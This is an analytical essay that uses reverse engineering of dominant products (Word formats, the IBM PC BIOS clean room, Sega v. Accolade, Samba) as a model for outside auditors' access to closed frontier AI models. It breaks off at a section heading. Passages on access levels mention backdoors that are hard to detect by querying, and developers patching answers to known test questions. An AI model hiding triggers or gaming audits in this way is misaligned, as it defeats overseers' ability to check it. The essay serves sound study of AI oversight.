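# Reverse engineering a dominant product as a model for auditors' access to frontier AI

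## Background: working with a dominant product, and examining a closed AI model

Interoperability is the ability of one product to exchange data with another or work with it. Companies often arrange it in advance by agreeing on an open standard, a published specification that anyone can use to build compatible products. Post-facto interoperability is the harder case, in which everyone else has to make their products work with one vendor's product that already dominates the market and follows no open standard. Rivals then depend on whatever technical data the vendor chooses to release. When that isn't enough, they turn to reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it functions.

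Independent auditors of advanced AI seem to be in a similar position. A few companies keep the most capable models on their own computers and decide what outsiders may see. Outsiders accept those terms or learn what they can from the model's behaviour. Software companies, courts and regulators have dealt with the problem of working with a dominant product since the 1980s, so auditors could look to their experience for methods. Those methods may not suit auditors, however, because auditors and rivals want different things.

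### How one product becomes the standard

Microsoft Word is an everyday example of a dominant product. People who write in Word send files to colleagues, whose safest choice for opening them is also Word. Each new user gives others another reason to choose it, which economists call a network effect. Once enough offices use Word, its file format becomes the standard in practice, and a rival word processor that garbles Word files loses customers before they have looked at its other features. The vendor has little reason to help rivals read the format, since clear documentation would make it easier for customers to leave.

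Word 97 through Word 2003 saved documents in a binary format with the extension .doc. *Microsoft Word Document 97-2003*, a 2005 National Archives entry in a British register of file formats, states that Microsoft did not make the format's structure public. Its description comes mainly from documentation that the makers of OpenOffice.org, a free rival to Office, produced by reverse engineering. A format record on the wiki of Lyrasis, an organisation that serves libraries and archives, lists an unofficial copy of a Word specification on a third party's website as apparently the only public documentation.

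In February 2008, Microsoft published its own specifications for the Word and Excel file formats, which ran to 210 and 349 pages. A few days later, the programmer Joel Spolsky explained why they were of limited use in *Why are the Microsoft Office file formats so complicated?* (Joel on Software, 2008). Word has a checkbox called "Keep With Next", which holds a paragraph on the same page as the one after it. A rival's programmer may need a minute to read that setting from the file and then weeks to rework the page layout so that the setting has the same effect and the customer's pages come out right.

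Spolsky concluded that the documents would save at most a few minutes of reverse engineering. He was exaggerating, but his reasoning is sound. A full specification is a written description complete enough for a stranger to build something that behaves as required. Microsoft had mostly described how Office arranges data in a file. Interface information also includes what each program must do in reply to the data it receives.

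### Why vendor-supplied data is weaker than an open standard

Vendors provide such data at their discretion, and it can go out of date without notice. Microsoft released some specifications for the Office 97 formats in 1997 under a restrictive licence and took them off its website in 1999. From 2006 it sent documents to anyone who asked by e-mail. Microsoft's *Mapping documents in the binary format* recounts that the company agreed to offer direct downloads in January 2008, after national standards bodies reviewing its newer Open XML format had asked about access. The Library of Congress' *Specifications for Digital Formats* preserves copies from that year. Readers can still use these copies if Microsoft withdraws its own, but the copies don't include later changes, and Microsoft has since revised the Word specification several times, as recently as August 2024.

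Patents or fees can also restrict use of the data. Microsoft's *Office File Formats* states that many of its freely available technical documents "include patented inventions". The restrictions were light in this case because Microsoft charged no royalty and placed the formats under its Open Specification Promise, a commitment not to enforce the relevant patents against people who implement them. But programmers commenting on the 2008 announcement disagreed about whether the promise was compatible with common free-software licences, and one pointed out that it covered only existing versions of each specification.

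The third weakness is that a rival has to copy the dominant product's defects. Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet, wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year, and Microsoft deliberately reproduced the error because Excel had to import 1-2-3 files. Later developers had the same problem with Microsoft's products. Slashdot's *Dark Corners of the OpenXML Standard* quotes Rob Weir, a critic of the Open XML format, who complained that implementers would have to reverse-engineer a 14-year-old version of Word to match its spacing. Sometimes versions of the dominant product behave differently. According to the European Commission's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML*, Office 2007 displayed a shape in one test file as a red triangle and Office 2010 displayed it as a green one, so the developers of LibreOffice, a successor to OpenOffice.org, had to choose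 which version to match. Most of the people the article quotes work on competing software, but anyone with both versions of Office could repeat the test.

Finally, once people depend on a product, even its vendor struggles to remove its defects. Some Excel files count dates from 1900 and others from 1904, a relic of the program's origins on the Macintosh. Excel does not silently convert one kind to the other because that could corrupt people's data. An open process at least lets participants propose a cleaner rule before millions of files depend on the bad one. But open standards carry old mistakes too, and a dominant vendor can sometimes impose an improvement faster than a committee could agree on it. Open XML became an international standard, yet LibreOffice's developers still had the trouble with the triangle.

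People still dispute whether vendors create such obstacles deliberately, though a rival has to do much the same work either way. In July 2025 the Document Foundation, which develops LibreOffice, accused Microsoft of making its current format needlessly complex to keep customers, as reported in OSnews' *An artificially complex XML schema as a lock-in tool*. Spolsky had attributed the older formats' complexity to slow computers, hurried programmers and decades of accumulated features.

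### Frontier models and the people who audit them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art. The core of such a model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. The weights come from training, in which a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, repeatedly compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answers the developer wants. Engineers write the training program but not the weights, which is one reason a model is hard to document.

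Developers release the weights of some models for anyone to download. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and outsiders send the model requests and receive its responses through an API.

An auditor is an outside body that tests a developer's model or checks the developer's claims, then reports a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification (confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training) from evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation running it). They think published information is too limited for either task because it rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They also think publishing more would solve only part of the problem, because some details should stay confidential.

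A competitor building a compatible product needs to match the dominant one in the situations customers meet, and customers will complain when it fails. An auditor has to judge what a model might do in situations nobody has tried, and nobody will complain about a danger the auditor overlooks until it does harm. Some of the evidence an auditor needs, such as interviews with staff or records of safety decisions, would not help a competitor much. An auditor can also keep what it sees secret, as long as it is free to publish its conclusion.

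The technical access that helps an auditor examine a system can also help someone copy it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. This is one of the reasons companies resist granting access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) names trade secrets and privacy as the main objections, and notes that even API access has allowed outsiders to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations on its outputs. The companies' worry is therefore reasonable, but it bears more on how they should grant access than on whether they should.

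### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted a vocabulary from security testing that most later work uses:

- Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing only its outputs. An auditor can run standard tests and search for prompts that provoke harmful answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or the raw reasoning text that many models write before answering. Probabilities help an auditor get a steadier estimate from fewer samples.
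- White-box access is the ability to inspect or run analyses on the weights and internal activity. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing, and can retrain the model slightly (fine-tuning) to find out whether a dangerous ability lies dormant.
- Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, logs, internal documents and staff. With it an auditor can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

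Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box testing falls short. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. An auditor cannot tell the model apart from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without correcting the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur defend black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works however the system is built. But they defend it as a minimum, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument for more access.

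An auditor can do white-box work without being given the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model's parameters. This would largely separate the auditor's needs from the competitor's.

Researchers define these labels differently, so a reader who learns only that an audit was "grey-box" cannot tell what the auditor could do. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box. It also classes access to raw reasoning text as black-box, although developers often hide that text from ordinary users.

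### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues also argue that, besides deep enough access to a model, an auditor needs information about the model and enough time to use both. In January 2026 they combined the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, versions from several stages of training, a version that does not refuse requests, raw reasoning text, safety filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, topics included in and left out of training, statements about the company's own tests, a list of safeguards with performance figures | At least 20 business days |
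| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Tool and sampling settings, a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal activity, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct inspection of safety filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

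The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but does not define. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the Code accepts, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more experimental. This is their interpretation, not a regulator's, and they worked from public information about what companies provide.

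The access evaluators got in practice fell short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the table. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. But they judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies.

More access to a model, more information about it or more time to study it can partly make up for less of the others. For example, an auditor short of time gets further with word probabilities, because it needs fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that the three are true substitutes. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may be easy to detect from the model's internal activity but very hard to find by querying, even for an auditor with the complete training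 data. Extensive internal reports are also of little use to an auditor who has only a week to read them.

By August 2026, few researchers disputed that deeper access allows more scrutiny, a view that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a "solidified academic consensus". The same report describes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those that companies and auditors have put in place. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations up to September had given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems.

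### Which conditions made outside access work for software?

Outsiders did learn to work with dominant software products, sometimes by reverse engineering and sometimes because a regulator forced the vendor to disclose. The comparison is useful to auditors only so far as the conditions behind those successes also hold for models. Four of them are specific enough to check:

- A rival could buy a copy of Word, keep it and study it for years, and the copy did not change. Does an auditor get a fixed version of a model for long enough, on terms the developer cannot revoke when the findings are unwelcome? Developers currently decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing it or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within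 days or weeks.
- A rival could tell whether it had succeeded, because the file opened correctly or it did not. If someone deliberately hides a fault in a model, do auditors find it, and with which kind of access?
- Word's file format was intricate but finite, and a patient team could describe the parts that mattered. Does anyone, the developer included, have a description of a model complete enough to check its behaviour against?
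- The law left room for outsiders, either by tolerating careful reverse engineering, such as the clean-room procedure in which one team studies a product and another builds from its description, or by ordering disclosure, as happened with Microsoft's server protocols. Does any law oblige an AI developer to admit an auditor, and does it protect the auditor's right to publish what it finds?

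## The IBM PC BIOS and Sega v. Accolade

The most influential case of outsiders matching a dominant product began with the IBM Personal Computer, launched in August 1981. IBM had hurried it to market using parts and software that any manufacturer could buy. The main exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program of about eight kilobytes stored on a chip. It started the computer and then performed small services for other programs, such as reading a key from the keyboard or a block of data from a disk. Programs for the IBM PC relied on those services, so a rival's computer could run those programs only if its BIOS responded the same way.

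IBM published the complete code of the BIOS in its technical reference manual but kept the copyright. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the functions it performs, so a rival could write a different program that did the same job. But two short programs that do the same job on the same processor tend to look alike, and an engineer who had read IBM's code could not easily show that a resemblance was a coincidence.

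Some companies copied the code anyway. IBM took action against Corona Data Systems, Eagle Computer and Handwell, all of which settled and had to rewrite their BIOSes. In 1983 a federal appeals court confirmed in Apple v. Franklin that copyright covers programs stored on chips. Franklin had copied Apple's system programs to build a compatible computer, and the court treated compatibility as a commercial goal that did not affect what copyright protects.

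IBM had not planned the BIOS as a barrier. David Bradley, who wrote it, recalled that his team did not expect clones. In remarks that Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS* reprints, he called the BIOS an after-the-fact protection that was "easy to work around", though it forced the cloners to do some work.

### The clean room, step by step

Compaq's founders wanted to sell a portable computer that would run every program for the IBM PC. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion recalls lawyers warning that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the whole project. Compaq therefore used a clean room, which kept the person who studied IBM's code apart from the one who wrote the replacement. Columbia Data Products used the same method for the first IBM PC clone, according to the Computer History Museum. Phoenix Technologies, a software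 company in Boston, followed with a BIOS that it licensed to other manufacturers. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* dates the completion of that BIOS to May 1984.

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Study.** One team reads the original. At Compaq this was a single programmer, whose task Canion compared to reading hieroglyphics. Whoever does this job can't write any of the new code.
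2. **Description.** The same team writes down what each part of the program does: which values another program must supply, what happens, and what comes back. The description leaves out how the original code achieves this.
3. **Legal check.** A lawyer reads the description and removes anything that reproduces the original's code. The lawyer has to decide which details a compatible product needs and which are merely the first programmer's choices. A memory address that other programs look up is necessary, for example, but the order in which IBM's routine performs its internal steps usually isn't.
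4. **Building.** A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. Phoenix took particular care over this. It chose a programmer with experience of a Texas Instruments processor and none of the Intel chips in IBM's machines, who was therefore unlikely to have come across IBM's code.
5. **Testing.** The company runs existing software on the new product. When a program fails, the studying team can correct or extend the description, but it can't show the builders the original. Phoenix kept a record of the exchanges between the two sides.

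A clean room produces evidence as well as code. If the company is accused of copying, it can show a court who wrote the code, what they had read and what they were given. Manufacturers considering a BIOS from Phoenix also needed that assurance, because IBM might have sued them too.

Companies still use the method. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), which a group of American trade-secret specialists drafted for public comment, suggests a written protocol, signed commitments from participants and a monitor who keeps protected information away from the builders. It also warns that a company can follow every recommendation and still have an ineffective clean room. The method is no defence against patent claims, because a patent holder can sue someone who arrived at the same invention independently.

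Compaq finished in nine months and launched its portable in November 1982. It sold 53,000 machines in the first year, for $111 million. Canion says he was shocked that none of Compaq's competitors had achieved the same degree of compatibility, and suggests they stopped short because the work was hard and they wanted to be first to market. He has an interest in telling it this way, and Kaypro Journal names Compaq among the companies whose own BIOSes mostly failed to match IBM's before Phoenix offered one to everybody. IBM had once pursued clone makers over the BIOS, but Tech Monitor later reported that it was making the BIOS available for anyone to license and had brought in Phoenix to handle the licensing.

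### One BIOS call in full

A program calls a BIOS service by placing numbers in the processor's registers, which are small storage slots, and then executing an "interrupt" instruction. Interrupt 10h (hexadecimal for 16) handles the screen. The processor reads the address of the BIOS's screen routine from entry 10h in a table at the bottom of memory and jumps to it. The routine then reads the register called AH, which holds the number of the screen function to run. Function 0Eh prints one character and moves the cursor forward.

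A description of this function, complete enough for a stranger to build it, fits in a few lines:

- **On entry:** AH holds 0Eh and AL holds the character's code. BH holds the number of the display page. BL holds the colour, which matters only in graphics modes.
- **Action:** Write the character at the cursor and move the cursor one column to the right. In text modes, keep the colours already set for that position.
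- **At the edges:** After the last column, go to the start of the next line. After the last line, scroll the screen up by one line. In text modes the new blank line takes its colours from the cursor's position just before the scroll, and in graphics modes it takes colour 0.
- **Special codes:** 07h sounds a beep. 08h moves the cursor back one column, unless it is already at the left edge. 0Ah moves it down a line, scrolling if necessary. 0Dh returns it to the start of the line.
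- **On return:** There is no result. The calling program can count on BX, CX, DX and the segment registers keeping their values.

To display a capital A, a program puts 0Eh in AH, 41h in AL and 0 in BH, then executes interrupt 10h. A programmer who has never seen IBM's code can write a routine from this description and check it by looking at the screen.

The real interface was somewhat larger than the official one. Ralf Brown's Interrupt List, a catalogue of PC calls that programmers compiled over many years, notes that IBM's two 1981 BIOS versions required BH to hold the page on display, and that on some machines the call destroys the value in another register, BP, when it scrolls the screen. A builder had to decide whether any program depended on such quirks. Other programs bypassed the calls, either by jumping to a fixed address inside the BIOS or by writing straight to the display's memory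 because that was faster. To support the jumps, Phoenix put its routines at the same addresses as IBM's. Reviewers tested clones with Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator, two programs that took such shortcuts. These complications added months of work, but they were limited in number, and builders could usually find the next one when a program crashed.

### Sega v. Accolade

Clone makers could read IBM's code in a manual, but Accolade, an American games publisher, had no such document when it decided to make games for Sega's Genesis console. It first considered a licence, but decided against it because Sega would have become the exclusive manufacturer of its games.

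The appeals court's opinion, *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (Reinhardt, 1992), describes what Accolade did next. The company bought a console and three Sega game cartridges. Its engineers wired a decompiler into the console's circuitry, which turned the games' object code (the ones and zeros that a processor executes) into instructions a programmer could read. They printed the instructions and looked for passages that the three games shared. Then they loaded the code back into a computer, changed it and watched what happened. They put their findings in a development manual, which by their account described what the console required and contained none of Sega's code. Accolade used the manual to adapt its own games, starting in 1990 with *Ishido*, which it had already released on other computers.

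Sega's next version of the console, the Genesis III, had a lock-out that checked each inserted cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A in a particular place in the game's code and would not run the game without them. If the console found the letters, it displayed a message for about three seconds saying that Sega had produced or licensed the game. Accolade discovered the problem in January 1991, when *Ishido* failed to run on a Genesis III at a trade show.

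An Accolade engineer, Mike Lorenzen, had earlier noticed a short piece of start-up code that appeared in every Sega game and seemed to do nothing, and had suggested in a memo that some future device might need it. Accolade now copied the code into a standard file of 20 to 25 bytes and included it in each game, which totaled 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes. Of the five more games it released in 1991, only *Onslaught* failed on the new console, apparently because a programmer had put the code in the wrong place.

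Sega sued in October 1991. The trial judge ordered Accolade to stop disassembling Sega's code and selling the resulting games, and then to recall them. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in August 1992 and gave its reasons in October.

Accolade had argued that copying is lawful if none of it ends up in the finished product. The court disagreed. Disassembly creates copies in computer files and on paper, and these intermediate copies can infringe copyright even if the company never sells them. Accolade therefore needed the defence of fair use, under which American courts excuse some unauthorised copying after weighing four factors:

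- **Purpose of the copying.** Accolade was in business to make money, but it had copied the code to learn what the console required, and then did its own creative work. The public also got more games.
- **Nature of the work.** Sega's programs contained functional elements that copyright doesn't protect, and people could not examine those elements without copying the code. The trial judge had ignored this factor, and the appeals court thought it important.
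- **Amount copied.** Accolade had copied entire programs. This counted against it, but only slightly, because it made such limited use of what it copied.
- **Effect on the market.** Players usually buy more than one game, and the court saw no basis for assuming that *Ishido* had significantly hurt sales of Sega's *Altered Beast*.

On the second factor, Reinhardt reasoned that a ban on disassembly would give a copyright owner a monopoly over a program's functions, which only a patent can properly give. Sega had no patent on the Genesis. The court held that disassembling a program is fair use when it is the only way to reach the program's unprotected elements and the person disassembling it has a legitimate reason.

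The trial judge had thought there were other ways, such as a clean room. Reinhardt called this clearly wrong. Programmers in a clean room need a specification to work from, and Accolade could get one only by disassembling the games. Compaq could skip disassembly because IBM had printed its code. A clean room can protect a company from claims that it copied code into its product, but someone still has to find out how the original works.

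Sega also argued that Accolade had infringed its trademark, since the console displayed a message with Sega's name whenever it ran an Accolade game. To show that Accolade could have avoided this, Sega produced two cartridges that its employee Takeshi Nagashima had modified, for about fifty cents in extra parts, to run on the Genesis III without the message. But Sega refused to let Accolade's engineers examine the cartridges or to explain how they worked. The court held that such a workaround counts only if people in the industry know of it or could readily find it, and it blamed Sega for the misleading message.

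The decision had limits. The court was ruling on a preliminary order, and Sega could still claim that the finished games infringed its copyright. The precedent bound only federal courts in the western states. The defence also depended on the facts of each case, and could fail if the vendor had published the information or the company had no good reason for wanting it.

### What other cases changed

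In a federal trial in California three years before Sega, a clean room served as a control experiment, showing which similarities would appear even without copying. NEC made processors that ran the same instructions as Intel's 8086 and 8088, and Intel accused it of copying their microcode, the low-level instructions that control which of a chip's transistors switch. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Gray (1989) held that copyright covers microcode, even though many of its sequences are short. NEC's engineers had not worked in a clean room, but for the trial NEC had an engineer write new microcode without access to either company's version. Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Gray accepted that the chip's function explained certain similarities and found no infringement.

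The next important case concerned Connectix, which sold a program that let people play Sony PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. In September 1998 it asked Sony for technical help, and Sony refused. Connectix's engineers had bought a PlayStation and extracted its BIOS from a chip. They ran the BIOS on their own computers alongside a simulation of the PlayStation's hardware, and used a debugger to watch the signals passing between the two. When they couldn't learn enough this way, they disassembled parts of the code. The same engineers studied Sony's BIOS and wrote the replacement, without the separation that Compaq's lawyers had insisted on.

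The Ninth Circuit ruled for Connectix. Canby (2000), in *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.*, rejected any distinction between studying a program and using it during development, because engineers typically test and revise as they learn. Sony argued that Connectix had made more copies than it needed, since it could have disassembled the whole BIOS once instead of running it every day. Canby answered that the method has to be necessary, but that courts shouldn't count how often engineers use it. The engineers had made most of the copies just by switching on their computers each morning. The court also accepted that Sony might lose some console sales to a legitimate competitor. Connectix's product did not stay on sale for long, because Sony later bought the rights to it and ended its development.

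The rulings for Accolade and Connectix concerned copies that never reached customers. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the US Supreme Court considered copied code in a released product. Google had used about 11,500 lines from Java, a widely used programming platform, in its Android phone software. The lines named and organised Java's ready-made functions, and Google copied them so that programmers could keep using the commands they knew. It wrote its own code to perform the functions. The Court ruled six to two that this was fair use, assuming without deciding that copyright covered the lines. A company that wants to reuse an interface therefore has a strong precedent, but it may still have to defend itself in a long lawsuit, as Google did for more than ten years.

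### Permissions in statute

European law gives companies more certainty because it states in advance what they may do. Article 5(3) of the EU Software Directive allows anyone with the right to use a copy of a program to observe, study or test how it functions to work out the ideas behind it, provided they do so while loading, running or storing the program as they are already entitled to. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this article broadly in SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012). World Programming had reproduced the functions of SAS's statistical software by studying how it behaved, without seeing its source code. The court held that copyright protects neither a program's functions nor the format of its data files.

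Article 6 covers decompilation, the translation of a program's code back into a form people can read. It applies only when someone creating an independent program cannot otherwise get the information needed to make it work with existing ones. They must have a right to use the program (or be working for someone who does), the information must not already be readily available, and they may decompile only the relevant parts. They cannot use what they learn for any other purpose, pass it on unless interoperability requires it, or use it to make a program whose code is substantially similar.

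These conditions seemed to rule out decompilation for any reason besides interoperability. In Top System v. Belgian State (2021), a Belgian government office had decompiled part of a program it used so that it could disable a faulty function. The Court of Justice held that Article 5(1) allows a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the conditions in Article 6. The purchaser may go only as far as the correction requires. A contract can set out how errors will be corrected, for instance by making the supplier responsible, but it can't exclude correction altogether. The ruling doesn't create a general right to look for faults.

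American fair use covers copying, but in 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately prohibited bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Someone who bypasses such a measure can be liable even if they copy nothing. Section 1201(f) makes an exception for reverse engineering. A person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a program may bypass such a measure for the sole purpose of identifying what an independent program needs to work with it. The information must not already have been readily available, and the reverse engineering must not otherwise infringe copyright. The person may also make tools for this purpose and share their findings, but only for interoperability.

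### Contracts that take the freedom away

A vendor can ask its customers to promise not to reverse-engineer the product. In Europe such a promise has little effect, because Article 8 of the Software Directive voids contract terms that contradict Article 6 or Article 5(3). American law has no equivalent rule.

Harold Bowers sold an add-on for a computer-aided design program, packaged with a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. A competitor, Baystate, studied the add-on and released its own. In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), an appeals court upheld a jury's finding that Baystate had broken the contract, for which the jury had awarded about $3.8 million. The court held that federal copyright law lets people give up by contract what fair use would otherwise allow. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point. He thought it mattered that Baystate had not negotiated the term, and warned that a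 vendor could now abolish fair use for its product by printing a sentence on the package.

Davidson v. Jung (2005) involved both contracts and the DMCA. Volunteers had worked out how Blizzard's games communicated with the company's online service, Battle.net, and wrote a free server called bnetd that players could use instead. To install the games, the volunteers had clicked to accept terms that banned reverse engineering, and the appeals court enforced those terms. It also rejected their defence under section 1201(f), even though they had built an independent program that worked with Blizzard's games, which is the purpose of the exception. Battle.net checked whether each player had a legitimate copy and bnetd did not, so people with pirated games could play on it.

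Reverse engineering that is lawful in Europe can therefore still lead to a large judgment in America. After World Programming won on copyright at the Court of Justice, SAS obtained a judgment of about $79 million against it in North Carolina, on claims that included fraud and breach of a licence term against reverse engineering. Programmers had seen this danger early. Cem Kaner, a writer on software testing, campaigned against a proposed law on software contracts that he regarded as the main effort of its time to ban reverse engineering, and pointed out that many programmers reverse engineer software routinely. Linux Today's *Battle brews over reverse engineering* reported similar worries about court decisions, including the fear that they would hinder people looking for flaws in commercial software.

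### Conditions for success

The successful projects all began with a lawful copy. Compaq could consult a published manual, while Accolade and Connectix bought consoles in shops. They could study these for as long as they liked, and the vendor had no practical way of taking them back. In 1992 an appeals court accepted that reverse engineering could be fair use, but ruled against Atari Games because it had obtained its copy of Nintendo's lock-out code from the Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. The European permissions and section 1201(f) also depend on a right to use the program. Users of closed AI models reach them only through the vendor's servers, so they have no copy to take apart.

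The interface was also small compared with the product. Accolade needed to know how a cartridge starts up and communicates with the console, but could ignore the artwork, sound and rules that made up most of a Sega game. A BIOS has a few dozen services, such as printing a character. Microsoft Word was a harder target because a rival had to reproduce its page layout as well as read its files.

Engineers could rely on the product to behave the same way each time. When Accolade's engineers changed one instruction and the game stopped working, they could restore the instruction, run the game again and confirm the cause. By repeating such experiments, they could build a description piece by piece, and anyone who doubted part of it could check that part on another console. If the Genesis had responded differently to the same cartridge from day to day, they would have needed many more trials to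 learn anything from a change.

Finally, the reverse engineers could tell when they had succeeded, because a game either ran on the console or didn't. Connectix's result was less clear-cut, since its program did not play PlayStation games as well as the console did. In one of the focus groups that Sony commissioned, players found one game "generally acceptable" and another "nearly unplayable". But the players could discover this by playing the games, without any information from Sony.

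## Microsoft's server protocols and Samba

Samba is free software that lets a computer running Linux or a similar system act as a file and print server for Windows PCs. To do that, it has to follow the same protocols as Microsoft's own servers. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange, such as a request to open a file and the possible replies. Samba's developers have spent more than thirty years keeping up with a product that Microsoft keeps changing, whereas the consoles that Accolade and Connectix studied stayed the same after purchase.

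For almost sixteen years, Samba's developers worked out most of these rules by observing how Microsoft's software behaved. Then, after a long competition case, they received Microsoft's documentation and could compare it with what they had learned from outside. The case also matters to auditors because authorities in Europe and the United States brought in technical experts to check whether Microsoft's disclosures were complete, a job much closer to an auditor's than anything Accolade's engineers did.

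### Learning a protocol by watching it

Andrew Tridgell released the first version of Samba in January 1992. It implemented SMB, a protocol that Barry Feigenbaum had invented at IBM in 1983 and that several companies had extended. Tridgell points out in *Myths About Samba* that he could not have been copying Windows NT, which came out in 1993. He wrote his program to work with networking software from Digital Equipment Corporation, and didn't find out for nearly two years that it also worked with Microsoft's. At first he understood little of what his program was sending. In *history pt 2*, Tridgell (1998) recalled filling parts of one reply with values copied from Digital's software without knowing what they meant.

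The methods became more systematic. In *How Samba was written*, Tridgell (2003) compared them to learning French by sitting in a café, writing down what the customers say and seeing what food arrives. Samba's developers recorded the traffic between Windows PCs and Windows servers until they could tell which part of a message held a file's size and which held its date. This taught them only the requests that Windows PCs made. To learn how a server reports errors, they had to cause some, such as by asking for a file that didn't exist or that belonged to someone else.

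They also wrote a program to look for requests that nobody had seen. A 16-bit command number allows about 64,000 possible commands, and the program tried all of them and noted which ones the server recognised. For each of these it sent one byte of blank data, then two, then three, until the server's response changed, which suggested that the length was right. It then replaced the blanks with file names and user names until the server accepted the request. To find out what the command had done, the program used known commands to check whether any file's size, date or name had changed.

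Once Samba had a working server, its developers could use a program to send the same random series of requests to it and to Microsoft's server. When the replies differed, the program repeated the series with one request left out. If the replies still differed, that request was irrelevant and the program dropped it. The program continued until only the few requests that caused the difference remained, which a programmer could then study.

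*Exploring SMB* (Tridgell, 2000) describes three uses of such testing, one of which concerned wildcards, the symbols that stand for unknown characters in a file search. Windows PCs translated a user's simple search into a pattern with five special characters. A few minutes of testing showed that the published documentation explained three of them wrongly. Tridgell wrote a program that created a file with a random name on the server, searched for it with a random pattern and compared the result with his current theory. He began with three letters and one special character so that he could make sense of each mismatch. After some days he had about 60 lines of code that handled every type of wildcard as Windows NT did.

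Samba also had to reproduce what a Windows server does when two programs try to open the same file. The result depends on what each program wants to do, what it will allow others to do, the file's name and whether both requests come over the same connection. Tridgell counted 432 combinations and tested each one against a Windows NT server. Samba could have relied on the resulting table, but he was dissatisfied because it didn't explain why the server behaved as it did. He offered a Samba T-shirt for the shortest function that would reproduce the table. About a dozen people made a serious attempt, and Paul Mackerras won with a short piece of logic.

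The third test, which covered how programs lock parts of a file, exposed a bug in Windows NT. After one series of four operations, the server sometimes failed to release a lock, and it returned the right result only about 20% of the time. Samba's developers could copy an error that the server made every time, but this result varied, so they couldn't fully check their own code against it.

Tridgell objects to calling any of this reverse engineering, a term he reserves for taking a program's code apart. He prefers "network analysis", partly because the team avoids techniques that might be legally controversial. Their work is still reverse engineering in the broader sense.

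### What watching could not recover in time

Microsoft made the largest set of extensions to SMB and kept some of them secret. Its PCs often worked badly with servers that lacked the extensions. Samba's developers could not begin studying an extension until Microsoft had released software that used it, so they were always behind.

The delay was worst for the domain controller, the server that checks people's passwords across an office network. Parts of its traffic are encrypted, so recording the traffic reveals little. In the talk *A Quarter Century of SambaXP*, long-standing Samba developer Lendecke (2026) credits progress on Windows NT partly to the French edition (French law restricted encryption at the time) and partly to creative use of Windows' internal log files. Samba released a domain controller in 2001, but Microsoft had already introduced a more elaborate system, Active Directory,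 with Windows 2000. Samba did not release a full replacement for Active Directory until December 2012, and it had Microsoft's documents for the last five of those years.

Rare behaviour was another problem. Windows XP occasionally asks a domain controller to confirm a certificate that lists the groups a user belongs to. Bartlett, a lead developer of the Active Directory replacement, told a conference that he never saw this request in his own tests and learned of it only when a contact in Russia reported a strange error (*A year with the Microsoft Docs*, 2009). An auditor has the same difficulty with a model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances, but can't wait for a user to report the failure.

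Samba's success was also awkward for its developers, because Microsoft cited it as proof that competitors did not need documentation. Jeremy Allison, another of the project's founders, had to explain at a European Commission hearing in November 2003 how they had built Samba and how much they still could not get to work.

### The European order and the trustee

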